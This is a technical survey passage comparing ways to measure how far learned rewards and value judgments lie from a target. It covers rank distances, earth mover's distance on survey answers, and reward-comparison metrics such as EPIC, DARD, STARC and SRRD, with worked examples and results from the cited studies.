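The cumulative share F_p(a_j) is the fraction of p at or below a_j. If the two cumulative shares differ by 30 points at some answer, any plan has to move at least 30% of the earth across the gap between that answer and the next.

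Suppose 40% of people answer 1 on a four-point scale, 30% answer 2, 20% answer 3 and 10% answer 4, while a model gives those answers 10%, 40%, 30% and 20% of the time. The cumulative shares for the first three answers are 40%, 70% and 90% for the people and 10%, 50% and 80% for the model. The gaps between these shares add up to 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. Dividing by 3, the longest possible move between answers, gives a distance of 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

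To compare two orderings, we can put one unit of earth at each place in the list. If the units are interchangeable, any two orderings of five options are at distance zero, because both have one unit in each of the five places. We therefore have to label each unit with its option and move it to that option's place in the other ordering. Only one plan does this, and the total distance the units move is the footrule, which is 8 for R and 6 for S.

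Fox and Wei study a version of the footrule that lets one option turn into another. Each option has a position in a fixed list of names, and turning one option into another adds the distance between their names to the total. For example, the ordinary footrule between the orderings CADB and BDAC is 8, because B and C each move three places and A and D each move one. If B and C swap names instead of moving, they add 1 each rather than 3, and the total falls to 4.

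Exchanges never reduce the distance if one of the orderings is the list of names itself, so R and S stay at 8 and 6 from ABCDE. When neither ordering follows the names, exchanges can hide almost all of their disagreement. Fox and Wei's results imply that the distance between two random orderings of a very long list is close to zero on this measure, as a share of the maximum, although the orderings disagree about roughly half of all pairs. Someone comparing two learned orderings with each other should therefore keep identities fixed, because the comparison is supposed to find errors such as putting honesty where cruelty should be.

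### Populations of rankings

The earth mover's distance is most useful when the target is a population whose members disagree. Achab, Korba and Clémençon (2018), in *Dimensionality Reduction and (Bucket) Ranking*, treat each possible ranking as a location. The amount of earth at a location is the share of people who hold that ranking, and the distance between two locations is the Kendall tau distance between their rankings.

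Suppose half of a population ranks three options ABC and the other half ranks them CBA, while a model spreads its rankings evenly over all six orders. The population and the model both split 50 to 50 on every pair, so pairwise shares show no difference at all. But the model puts a sixth of its rankings on each of ACB, BAC, BCA and CAB, which nobody in the population holds. Each of these is one neighbor swap from either ABC or CBA. The cheapest plan leaves a sixth of the earth at ABC and a sixth at CBA, and moves the remaining four sixths by one swap each:

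4 × 1/6 × 1 = 2/3

No plan can cost less, because all of that earth has to travel at least one swap.

Achab and colleagues prove that the summed differences between pairwise probabilities never exceed the earth mover's distance, so pairwise data give a lower bound on it, which here is 0. They also show that the bound is exact when one of the two distributions consists of a single ordering. An ordinary reward model produces one fixed ordering of the replies to a prompt, so its distance to a population is the average number of reversed pairs between its ordering and each person's. An evaluator can calculate that average from pairwise shares alone.

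The extra information matters only when the learned account is itself a distribution, such as one over reward functions. In the divided population, any single ordering is 1.5 from the target, because on average it reverses half of the three pairs. ABC, which half of the people hold, is therefore as far from the target as BAC, which nobody holds. The model that spreads probability evenly over all six orderings is 2/3 from the target, and a model that has learned the two camps is at 0.

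The measurement needs much more data than pairwise shares do, because it requires complete rankings from individuals, and ten options have more than 3.6 million possible rankings. Voting researchers have a less demanding alternative, the positionwise distance. It records how often voters put each candidate in each place, then compares these distributions by earth mover's distance. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2025) extends it to elections with different numbers of candidates. Because the positionwise distance is meant to compare the structure of unrelated elections, it matches up the candidates in whatever way makes the elections look most alike. An evaluator of learned values would have to remove that step, or a population that unanimously ranks ABC would be at distance zero from one that unanimously ranks CBA.

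With identities fixed, this method detects the divided population, because the people always rank B second while the model puts B in each place a third of the time. But it misses other differences. Suppose a population splits evenly between ABC, BCA and CAB. Each option is then in each place a third of the time, just as in the model that spreads evenly over all six orders. Yet two thirds of the people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

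| Population compared with an even spread over all six orders | Summed gaps in pairwise shares | Summed earth mover's distances between places | Earth mover's distance between rankings, Kendall cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half ABC, half CBA | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| A third each ABC, BCA, CAB | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The columns use different units, so only the zeros are comparable. If the full calculation takes too much work, an evaluator could report both of the summaries that take less, since in these two cases each detects what the other misses.

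### Survey answers

Most applications to values use survey answers, because pollsters already publish what share of people gave each one. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared nine language models with the US public and 60 demographic groups on 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls. They chose the earth mover's distance because the answers usually have an order. If everyone answers "A great deal", a model that always answers "A fair amount" is closer to the public than one that always answers "Not at all", but measures that ignore the order rate the two models as equally wrong. To get an alignment score, Santurkar and colleagues numbered each question's answers from 1 to N, divided the distance by N − 1, subtracted the result from 1, and averaged over the questions.

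By this score, most models of the time were about as far from the US public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Training on human feedback tended to lower the score. The original davinci model scored 0.79 with political moderates, and text-davinci-003, a descendant trained on human feedback, scored 0.71. The researchers noted that the newer model tended to express only a group's dominant view, for example by giving Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

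In 2025, Elle extended the method to reward models by using a softmax to turn their scores into percentages. A softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Elle then used the earth mover's distance for answers with an order and the Jensen-Shannon distance for those without one. The Jensen-Shannon distance compares the percentages answer by answer and ignores how the answers are arranged.

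The seven reward models differed considerably in their overall scores but tended to rank the demographic groups in a similar order. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67 over all groups and 0.91 for income groups. The ranking of groups is probably more reliable than the overall scores, because the softmax depends on the scale of the rewards. If two answers have rewards 1 point apart, doubling all the rewards raises the better one's share from 73% to 88% and changes the distance from the public, even though the same answer still has the higher reward. Some of the differences in overall score could reflect how widely each model's rewards are spread.

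In 2026 several groups of researchers calculated both the earth mover's distance and a measure that ignores order, and some of their conclusions depend more than others on which measure is used. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had language models answer 59 economic survey questions as if they were members of the public. They compared three base models, trained only to continue text, with versions of the same models trained further as assistants. Their measure that ignores order was the total variation distance, the smallest share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the public's. On both measures, every base model was closer to the public than its assistant version was in every condition.

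Whether the base models did well depended on the measure. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared them with a uniform distribution, which gives every answer the same share. The base models beat it in 20 of 21 comparisons by earth mover's distance, but in only 11 of 21 by total variation. They often gave one answer too small a share and a neighboring answer too large a share. The earth mover's result is reassuring if the goal is to know whether a model leans the right way, but the total variation result matters more to someone who needs the actual percentages.

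### Spacing

Numbering the answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 makes every step the same size, though nothing in the answers' wording justifies this. Suppose everyone says "Not too much", model X always says "A great deal" and model Y always says "Not at all". With even steps, X is two steps away and Y is one. If the step from "Not too much" to "Not at all" counts as 3 because it separates some support from none, and the other steps still count as 1, Y becomes the more distant model. The formula in *ChronoCulture* has a term for each gap, so an evaluator can use uneven steps but has to justify them.

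The answers often have no clear order. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, point out that only about 40% of the answer sets in Santurkar and colleagues' collection are properly ordered. Santurkar and colleagues had partly allowed for this by leaving out refusals and placing answers such as "About the same" at the average of the others. Elle avoided most of the problem by using 493 questions with ordered answers. Merzlyakova and colleagues instead reported the earth mover's distance, the Jensen-Shannon distance and an equal mix of the two. They warn that the Jensen-Shannon distance can exaggerate differences when some answers are rare.

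The footrule also treats the places in a ranking as evenly spaced. If we space the five places by the target values 10, 6, 5, 4 and 0 instead, R's total movement is 20 and S's is 18. The gap shrinks from a third of S's distance to a ninth, because much of R's extra distance came from counting the short steps between B, C and D as full places. Kumar and Vassilvitskii add weights for places and items to the footrule in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*.

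### Near misses and fence-sitting

A more serious objection is that the earth mover's distance can give a good score to a model whose answers match nobody's. If everyone answers "A great deal" and the model always answers "A fair amount", the model is one step away on a scale with three steps, which gives an alignment score of 0.67. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.66 with people who call themselves very conservative. A score like that could come from a model that gives the right answer to many questions and is badly wrong on others, or from one that is slightly wrong on all of them.

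Measuring how far answers move especially favors models that avoid the extremes. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that played middle-aged American men on a ten-point religiosity question. It put 90% of its answers on 5, while the most common human answer was 10, given by 37% of the men. A model that always answers 5 is at most five of the scale's nine steps from anyone, so its normalized distance can't exceed 0.56 whatever people believe, while the distance for a model that always answers 10 can reach 1.

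Flat distributions have a similar advantage. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (*Speak vs. Know*, 2026) asked language models to write out the percentage of people who would give each answer, and compared the results with surveys from 66 countries and regions. For one model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, Mongolia ranked second in alignment, although the model had been trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers in the survey were spread almost evenly across the options, and so were the percentages the model wrote.

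Liu and colleagues also compared these written percentages with the probabilities that the models assigned when they had to pick an answer. The written percentages had higher alignment scores (0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 to 0.80) but were about equally accurate at identifying the most common human answer. Part of this advantage was justified, because human opinion was more spread out than the models' own choices. But on 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest written percentage was not the one the model would actually give, so a model could score well for behavior that users would never see. Switching to total variation wouldn't solve this problem. Liu and colleagues reached the same conclusions with both distances in their main experiments.

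Defenders of the earth mover's distance can answer that a near miss *should* count as a smaller error than a complete miss, and that evaluators who disagree can change the distances between answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) notes that total variation is an earth mover's distance in which any two different answers are 1 apart. Its own evaluation uses the ordinary earth mover's distance for ordered answers and total variation for the rest. Rewarding exact matches with the most common answer has worse problems. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) describes a test that measures how often a model's answer is more typical of people than a randomly chosen person's answer. A model that always gives the most common answer scores even better than people on this test, because people sometimes give unusual answers. The earth mover's distance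 penalizes the same model for leaving out the other answers people give.

Evaluators can also report what kind of error a distance represents. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which compares simulated business decisions with human ones, separates the mismatch in the average from the mismatch in the spread. Suppose half of the people answer 1 and half answer 3. A model that always answers 2 is at distance 1, with the right average but no spread. A model that splits evenly between 2 and 4 is also at distance 1, but it has the right spread and an average that is one step too high. A developer would need to fix these two errors differently, and the distance alone doesn't show which one is present.

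## The case for comparing reward values

Counting reversed pairs and adding up moves both give a learned reward a distance of zero from the target if it ranks every option correctly. Suppose a learned reward gives the five replies the values 100, 6, 5, 4 and 0. The order is right, but an assistant often has to choose between methods whose results are uncertain. One method might reliably produce B, while a riskier one produces A half the time and E the other half. Under the target, the reliable method is worth 6 and the gamble 5. Under the learned reward, the gamble is worth 50, so training on it would steer the assistant toward the gamble. Even a gamble with only a one-in-ten chance of A, worth 1 under the target, would be worth 10 under the learned reward, more than B.

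*STARC*, by Skalse and colleagues, restates the standard result that two sets of values rank every possible gamble the same way only if multiplying one set by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. For example, doubling the target's values of 10, 6, 5, 4 and 0 and adding 3 gives 23, 15, 13, 11 and 3, which lead to the same choices. No such change turns the target's values into 100, 6, 5, 4 and 0, so those values rank some gambles differently.

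The Pearson correlation ignores exactly these harmless changes. If x and y are the two values of each option, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, the correlation is

ρ = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ (x − x̄)² × Σ (y − ȳ)²)

The target's values differ from their average by 5, 1, 0, −1 and −5, and the learned values differ from their own average by 77, −17, −18, −19 and −23. The products of the paired differences add up to 502, and the squared differences add up to 52 for the target and 7,432 for the learned values. The correlation ρ is therefore 502 / √(52 × 7,432), or about 0.81, and the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ) / 2), is about 0.31.

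Another learned reward might give the replies 10, 5.4, 5.6, 4 and 0. It reverses B and C, but its Pearson distance from the target is only 0.06, and it still ranks B above the even gamble between A and E. This second learned reward is closer to the target than the first by Pearson distance, though not by pair count, and it is safer if the assistant will face gambles.

### Ranks in place of values

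Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation of the options' ranks. Without ties, it has a simpler formula,

rho = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places an option has moved and n is the number of options. For five options this is 1 minus a twentieth of the summed squares. The last column below shows the Pearson correlation if each learned reward assigns the target's own five values in its own order, so that P gives 10 to B and 6 to A.

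| Ordering | Sum of squared moves | Spearman's rho | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Q | 2 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| R | 20 | 0 | −0.29 |
| S | 10 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

Spearman's rho separates R from S, but it can't detect the gamble problem, because the values 100, 6, 5, 4 and 0 have a rho of 1 with the target. R's Pearson correlation with the target is below zero, because R gives its lowest value to reply A, which accounts for almost half of the variation in the target's values. P and Q still tie, since each swaps two replies whose values differ by 4 points. Comparing values penalizes a mistake more when the options are far apart in value, wherever they rank.

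### Shaping

Correlation can be badly misleading when the rewards belong to steps in a sequence. For example, a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen and earns 1 for each step it stays in the kitchen. Each step counts half as much as the one before, so γ = 1/2. A developer adds potential shaping, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with a potential of 4 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
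|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −4 | −0.625 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | −1 | 0.625 |

The best policy under both the original and shaped rewards is to go to the kitchen and stay there, even though the correlation between the two rewards is −0.07. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form never changes which policies are best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives the converse. If we know nothing about the environment or the reward, potential shaping is the only transition-based addition that is sure to leave the best policies unchanged, apart from changes of unit and zero point.

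*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in tasks that end, the potential must also be zero in every final situation. For a chatbot that gives one reply per prompt, shaping then subtracts the same number from the reward for every reply to that prompt. This can still greatly lower a correlation calculated over several prompts. Suppose the target reward scores two replies to one prompt 1 and 0, and does the same for a second prompt, while a learned reward scores the first pair 11 and 10 and the second pair 1 and 0. The correlation over all four replies is 0.10, but it is 1 if we first subtract each prompt's average reward.

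### EPIC

Subtracting the prompt's average is a simple case of canonicalization, which converts all rewards that differ only by shaping into one standard form. EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, does the same for longer tasks. Gleave and colleagues define the canonical form of a reward R for a move from situation s to s′ by action a as

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

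E is the average over an action A and situations S and S′, all drawn independently. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and subtracts a constant. A higher potential at s lowers the reward for this move and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the effect. The potential at s′ cancels in a similar way.

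In the shaped version of the kitchen task, the average reward is −2.5 for moves out of the kitchen, 1 for moves out of the hall, and −0.75 for all moves. The canonical reward for going from the hall to the kitchen is therefore 2 + 0.5 × (−2.5) − 1 − 0.5 × (−0.75) = 0.125. The original reward gives 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 × 0.25, which is also 0.125.

The second step is to draw a sample of moves and calculate the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards over it. EPIC is therefore unaffected by shaping, positive rescaling and added constants. It also requires no information about which moves are possible. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because a move that is impossible in training may become possible in use. In one of their examples, two rewards on a small grid lead to the same best route if the agent always moves where it intends. If the agent sometimes slips, one of the rewards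 makes a longer route around a cliff worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, even though a trained agent that never slips would take the same route under either.

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two baselines. One correlates the total rewards of whole episodes. The other searches shaped and rescaled versions of one reward for the version nearest to the other reward. In a task where an agent moves along a line to reach its center, the baselines gave distances of 0.56 and 0.58 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave a distance of less than 0.001. Comparing all the rewards in this task took 31 hours with the search and less than two hours with each of the other methods.

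They then tested whether EPIC predicts the results of training. In PointMaze, an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal, and a second maze has the wall in a different place. The researchers learned rewards in four ways from data generated by the true reward. Two of these rewards were learned with AIRL, which infers a reward from an expert's behavior. The researchers also designed a fifth reward, Mirage, to mislead the distance measures. They trained agents on each reward nine times and scored them by the true reward. Scores closer to zero are better.

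| Reward | EPIC, random moves | EPIC, expert's moves | EPIC, mixture | Return, first maze | Return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, situations only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, situations and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
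| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones whichever sample it used. This was a fairly easy test, because no reward fell between the two groups. The preference-based reward was farther from the true reward than the regression reward was, but it produced the better agents in the second maze, possibly by chance. AIRL trains an agent alongside the reward, and those agents did well in the first maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. Someone who judged the rewards by those agents would have approved both, but new agents trained on the finished rewards failed.

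Mirage shows how much the distance depends on the sample. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random exploration seldom reaches that spot and the expert has no reason to go there, so on either sample Mirage is closer to the true reward than any learned reward is. The same can happen with the five replies if A is missing from the sample. The remaining learned values, 6, 5, 4 and 0, then match the target perfectly, and the distance doesn't reflect the 100.

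Gleave and colleagues reply that no test can detect errors on moves it doesn't cover, and that this includes training an agent and watching it. They recommend sampling broadly from plausible moves, and mixing random and expert behavior did change Mirage's distance to 0.397. But Mirage was still about as close as the better AIRL reward. The researchers also had an expert policy to mix in, which evaluators of a new task may lack. Pairwise accuracy depends on the sample too, so this objection doesn't favor counting reversed pairs.

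### DARD

EPIC's use of arbitrary moves is a problem when the reward is a neural network. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Nothing like this appears in a reward model's training data, so the model's value for the move is arbitrary, but EPIC includes such values in its averages.

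Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to pick moves that could plausibly happen:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a situation that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′. The last term can still include slightly unrealistic moves, because S″ need not be reachable from S′. DARD is unaffected by the same changes as EPIC and also ends by computing the Pearson distance.

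Wulfe and colleagues tested both measures in Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. They trained the learned rewards to match a shaped version of the true reward. One hand-built reward equals the shaped reward on possible moves and returns random noise on impossible ones. They trained one regression model on shuffled moves, so its training data included the kind of impossible move that EPIC uses. The distances below come from random behavior, and higher returns are better.

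| Reward | DARD, Balls | EPIC, Balls | Return, Balls | DARD, Reacher | EPIC, Reacher | Return, Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, noise on impossible moves | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Regression, shuffled moves | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
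| Preference comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC put the ordinary regression model 0.690 from the true reward, although agents trained on it did as well as any. The model trained on shuffled moves was only 0.014 away, which supports the explanation that impossible moves caused the large distance. In Reacher, EPIC placed the preference-based reward closer than the regression reward, although agents trained on the preference-based reward earned less than half as much. Wulfe and colleagues conclude that EPIC fails to predict returns for learned models. But the two distances differ by 0.017, only about one and a half standard errors, which suggests that EPIC couldn't distinguish the rewards. DARD ranked them correctly, with a difference of nearly five standard errors, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 give little indication of such a large drop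 in return.

The tests somewhat favored DARD. In Bouncing Balls, the researchers gave the reward models the squared distance between positions before and after a move because this input makes impossible moves a problem. They also lengthened the time steps in Reacher so that neighboring moves would have clearly different rewards. DARD did badly in PointMaze, where neighboring moves have almost the same reward. On random moves, its distance between a reward learned by regression and the true reward was 0.195, compared with 0.015 for EPIC, probably because little except noise remains after DARD removes what neighboring moves have in common. DARD's distance fell to 0.016 when the researchers made the time steps five times longer.

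In the second row of the table, the shaped reward is at distance zero from the true reward on both measures, but in Bouncing Balls, agents trained on the shaped reward scored 12.0 and agents trained on the true reward scored 9.6. The theorem about shaping concerns the best possible policy, which training may not find. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a badly chosen potential can slow learning by any amount. A distance that ignores shaping can therefore show that the same behavior is optimal under two rewards, but an evaluator needs other evidence to predict how well a particular training run will go.

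Canonicalization is still useful. Without it, the Pearson distance between the true and shaped rewards was 0.642 in Bouncing Balls and 0.369 in Reacher. The distance was nearly the same for every learned reward, good or bad, because the shaping hid all other differences between the rewards.

### STARC

EPIC and DARD also count some differences that can't affect behavior. Suppose the kitchen door sticks half the time. One reward gives 10 for getting through and 0 for failing, and another gives 5 either way. Both average 5 per attempt, and the robot can't control whether the door opens, so the two rewards rank all policies the same. *STARC* calls this kind of change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next situations while keeping the average fixed. STARC relies on a theorem that two rewards rank all policies the same in a given environment exactly when they differ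 only by potential shaping, positive rescaling and S′-redistribution.

A forerunner of this work, *A general framework for reward function distances*, argues that EPIC and DARD are ad hoc and account for only some of the relevant changes. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a general recipe with three steps:

1. Canonicalize both rewards with a linear function c that removes shaping and S′-redistribution.
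2. Divide each result by its size n, which removes the unit. (A reward that is zero everywhere stays as it is.)
3. Measure the distance between the two results with a metric m.

The evaluator can choose c, n and m, within limits. One choice for the first step is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

S′ is now drawn from the situations that can actually follow s and a, and V is the expected total discounted reward from each situation under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution. Shaping by Φ lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), so the potentials cancel. In the two-room task, VAL gives the same canonical values as EPIC if the robot can always move where it chooses and V comes from choosing at random, but the two would differ if the door were sticky.

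For the second step, n could be the Euclidean length of the reward, treated as a vector, or the gap between the best and worst returns that any policy can achieve. Dividing by n puts every reward on a sphere, and the third step measures the distance between two rewards on that sphere. Skalse and colleagues prove that every distance made this way gives both upper and lower bounds on regret.

| Measure | Ignores unit and zero point | Ignores shaping | Ignores S′-redistribution | Needs |
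|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Pearson distance | Yes | No | No | Rewards on a sample of moves |
| EPIC | Yes | Yes | No | Rewards on arbitrary moves |
| DARD | Yes | Yes | No | A model of the environment |
| STARC with VAL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sampled next situations and a value function |

Skalse and colleagues also criticize how DARD uses the environment. DARD's canonical form can change if we apply the formula a second time, and rewards for impossible moves can still affect it. In their example, an environment cycles through three situations whatever the agent does, and two rewards that differ only on impossible moves have a DARD distance above zero.

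Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 situations and four actions. They calculated how closely each measure tracked the regret of optimizing one reward and scoring the result by the other. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC using VAL with the same kind of length and distance. Switching to sums of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. VAL did better than EPIC's canonical form in 40 of 42 combinations of length and distance. The choice of length and distance can matter more than the canonical form, since one combination cut the correlation for EPIC's form to 0.052.

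The comparison measured regret in the same environment that STARC had information about. EPIC omits that information by design so that its result will hold if the environment changes, but the experiment did not measure this benefit.

STARC is also harder to calculate accurately in larger tasks. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues used sampling to estimate the distances between the true reward and four others. The estimates were 0.90 for a shaped version, 1.26 for a reward with a second goal, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed. The order is right, but the first distance should have been zero. The researchers think the errors accumulated because the estimate sums absolute values, which makes all noise positive. An evaluator could use such estimates to rank several learned rewards, but could learn very little from a single estimate of 0.90.

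### Sparse data

All of these calculations need rewards for many moves, but recorded data may cover only a few. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a grid with 100 squares. There are at least 10,000 ways to pair a starting square with a destination, but an agent that can only step to a neighboring square will make fewer than 400 different moves. When EPIC estimates its averages from recorded rewards, it divides by the number of moves that should be in the data, so each missing move in effect counts as a reward of zero.

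They demonstrated the effect with eight situations and 1,000 randomly chosen potentials. The unshaped reward for every move was 1. With every move present, EPIC correctly gave the same canonical reward each time. With a third of the moves missing, the canonical rewards had a standard deviation of 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36.

Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), has a longer canonical form:

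C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ and S₂ are the situations that follow s′ and s, S₃ contains every starting situation in the sample, and S₄ contains the situations that follow those. The first three averages resemble EPIC's but leave some shaping behind. The other four remove the rest, using situations S₅ and S₆ that follow S₁ and S₂. Most of these averages need only the kinds of moves in the sample. The researchers prove that if the only missing moves don't follow the environment's normal course, the worst-case error from leftover shaping is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's.

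One experiment on two 20-by-20 grids compared separate samples from a reward and a shaped version of it, so the correct distance was zero. SRRD approached zero with less data than EPIC or DARD did. When the agent could move only to neighboring squares, the sample always covered less than 10% of all conceivable moves, and EPIC did little better than a plain correlation.

In a second experiment, the researchers used the distances to identify which agent had produced a given reward, by finding the most similar rewards from known agents. They did this in seven settings, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of the 28 cases. Its accuracy averaged about 74%, compared with 70% for both EPIC and DARD and 67% for the plain Pearson distance. The advantage was generally largest for handwritten rewards, and the researchers had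 added shaping to some of these themselves. Recognizing an agent is a different task from judging how far a reward lies from a target, so these results provide little evidence about the size of the distances.

SRRD is most useful when only recorded rewards are available. An evaluator who has the reward model can use it to compute the reward value of any move, but some of those values are meaningless, as Wulfe and colleagues pointed out. Nyanhongo and colleagues also object to STARC because calculating a value function can take about as much work as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid.

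### Where the target values come from

Yu and colleagues recommend these distances for datasets that include the true rewards. Most human datasets don't include them, and a ranking such as ABCDE is the same whether A is worth 10 or 100.

The Bradley-Terry model offers a partial answer because it infers the gaps between values from people's choices, but it works poorly for large gaps. If B has a value of 6 and A has a value of 20, the model predicts that people will choose B less than once in a million comparisons. If A's value is 100, it predicts they will choose B even less often. No realistic number of comparisons between A and B could show whether A's value is 20 or 100, and an error of this kind makes the learned reward at the start of this section dangerous.

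Asking people about gambles would work better. If someone has no preference between B for certain and a 60% chance of A with a 40% chance of E, then B's value lies 60% of the way from E's to A's, as it does in the target. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient already allows these comparisons. If the ranked options include gambles, counting reversed pairs can also detect a reward that overvalues A. Much of the disagreement over whether to compare orderings or reward values is therefore about what people should be asked to rank. But people would have to judge probabilities consistently, and each comparison would take more thought.

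Gleave and colleagues suggest that evaluators with no target could compare learned rewards with one another and look for clusters. They think a large cluster is more likely to be right, since several methods reached the same result. This is reasonable if the methods make independent errors, but reward models trained on the same human data could easily share a mistake.

Researchers still use value-based distances where a simulator or a convention supplies the reward values. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to check reward models that judge images, and reports that fine-tuning brought them closer to the true reward in every environment tested. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, use EPIC for agents that act through text. Because their rewards depend only on the current situation, the researchers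 skip canonicalization and calculate the plain Pearson distance. A reward model trained on household tasks had a distance of 0.21 from the target on those tasks and 0.62 on web shopping, corresponding to correlations of 0.91 and 0.24.

The target in that benchmark is mostly a convention. When an expert completes a task in ten steps, each step adds a tenth to the reward, however hard it was. A reward model that gave more credit to the harder steps would be farther from the target.

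Rewards that come with a simulator can be wrong in more serious ways. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers trained simulated humanoids to walk and crawl. Nine of the 67 resulting policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. They then wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backward and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much. A learned reward at distance zero from the benchmark's reward would also reward this hopping and rocking.

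## The case for including the trained policy in the score

In Bouncing Balls, agents trained on a shaped reward outscored agents trained on the true reward. No distance could have predicted this, because no reward can be closer to the true reward than the true reward itself. Some researchers conclude that a useful score must also account for the initial policy and the training algorithm, because the harm an error does depends on both.

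Developers usually train language models by policy gradient. The model produces some outputs, the learned reward scores them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a simplified version in which each output y has an adjustable number, its logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the logits can move independently and the steps are small, the logit of y changes at the rate

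π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the current probability of y, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's current average reward. An output's logit rises if its reward is above the average, and it moves faster the more often the policy produces that output.

### Flat rewards

Suppose an assistant gives replies B, C and D each a third of the time and almost never gives A or E. A learned reward scores replies A to E as 10, 5.01, 5, 4.99 and 0. It ranks every pair correctly, and its Pearson distance from the target is only 0.10. But B, C and D all score within 0.01 of the average, and A, which scores far above the average, has almost no probability. By the formula, training will hardly change the assistant.

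Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this problem by the reward variance:

reward variance = Σ π(y) × (r(y) − V)²

Over B, C and D alone, the variance is 0.67 under the target and 0.00007 under the learned reward. The two rewards still correlate perfectly, because correlation doesn't depend on scale, so an evaluator who calculated the Pearson distance on the assistant's own replies would miss the problem.

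Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller and nothing else in the bound changes, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to the target reward as well as the learned one.

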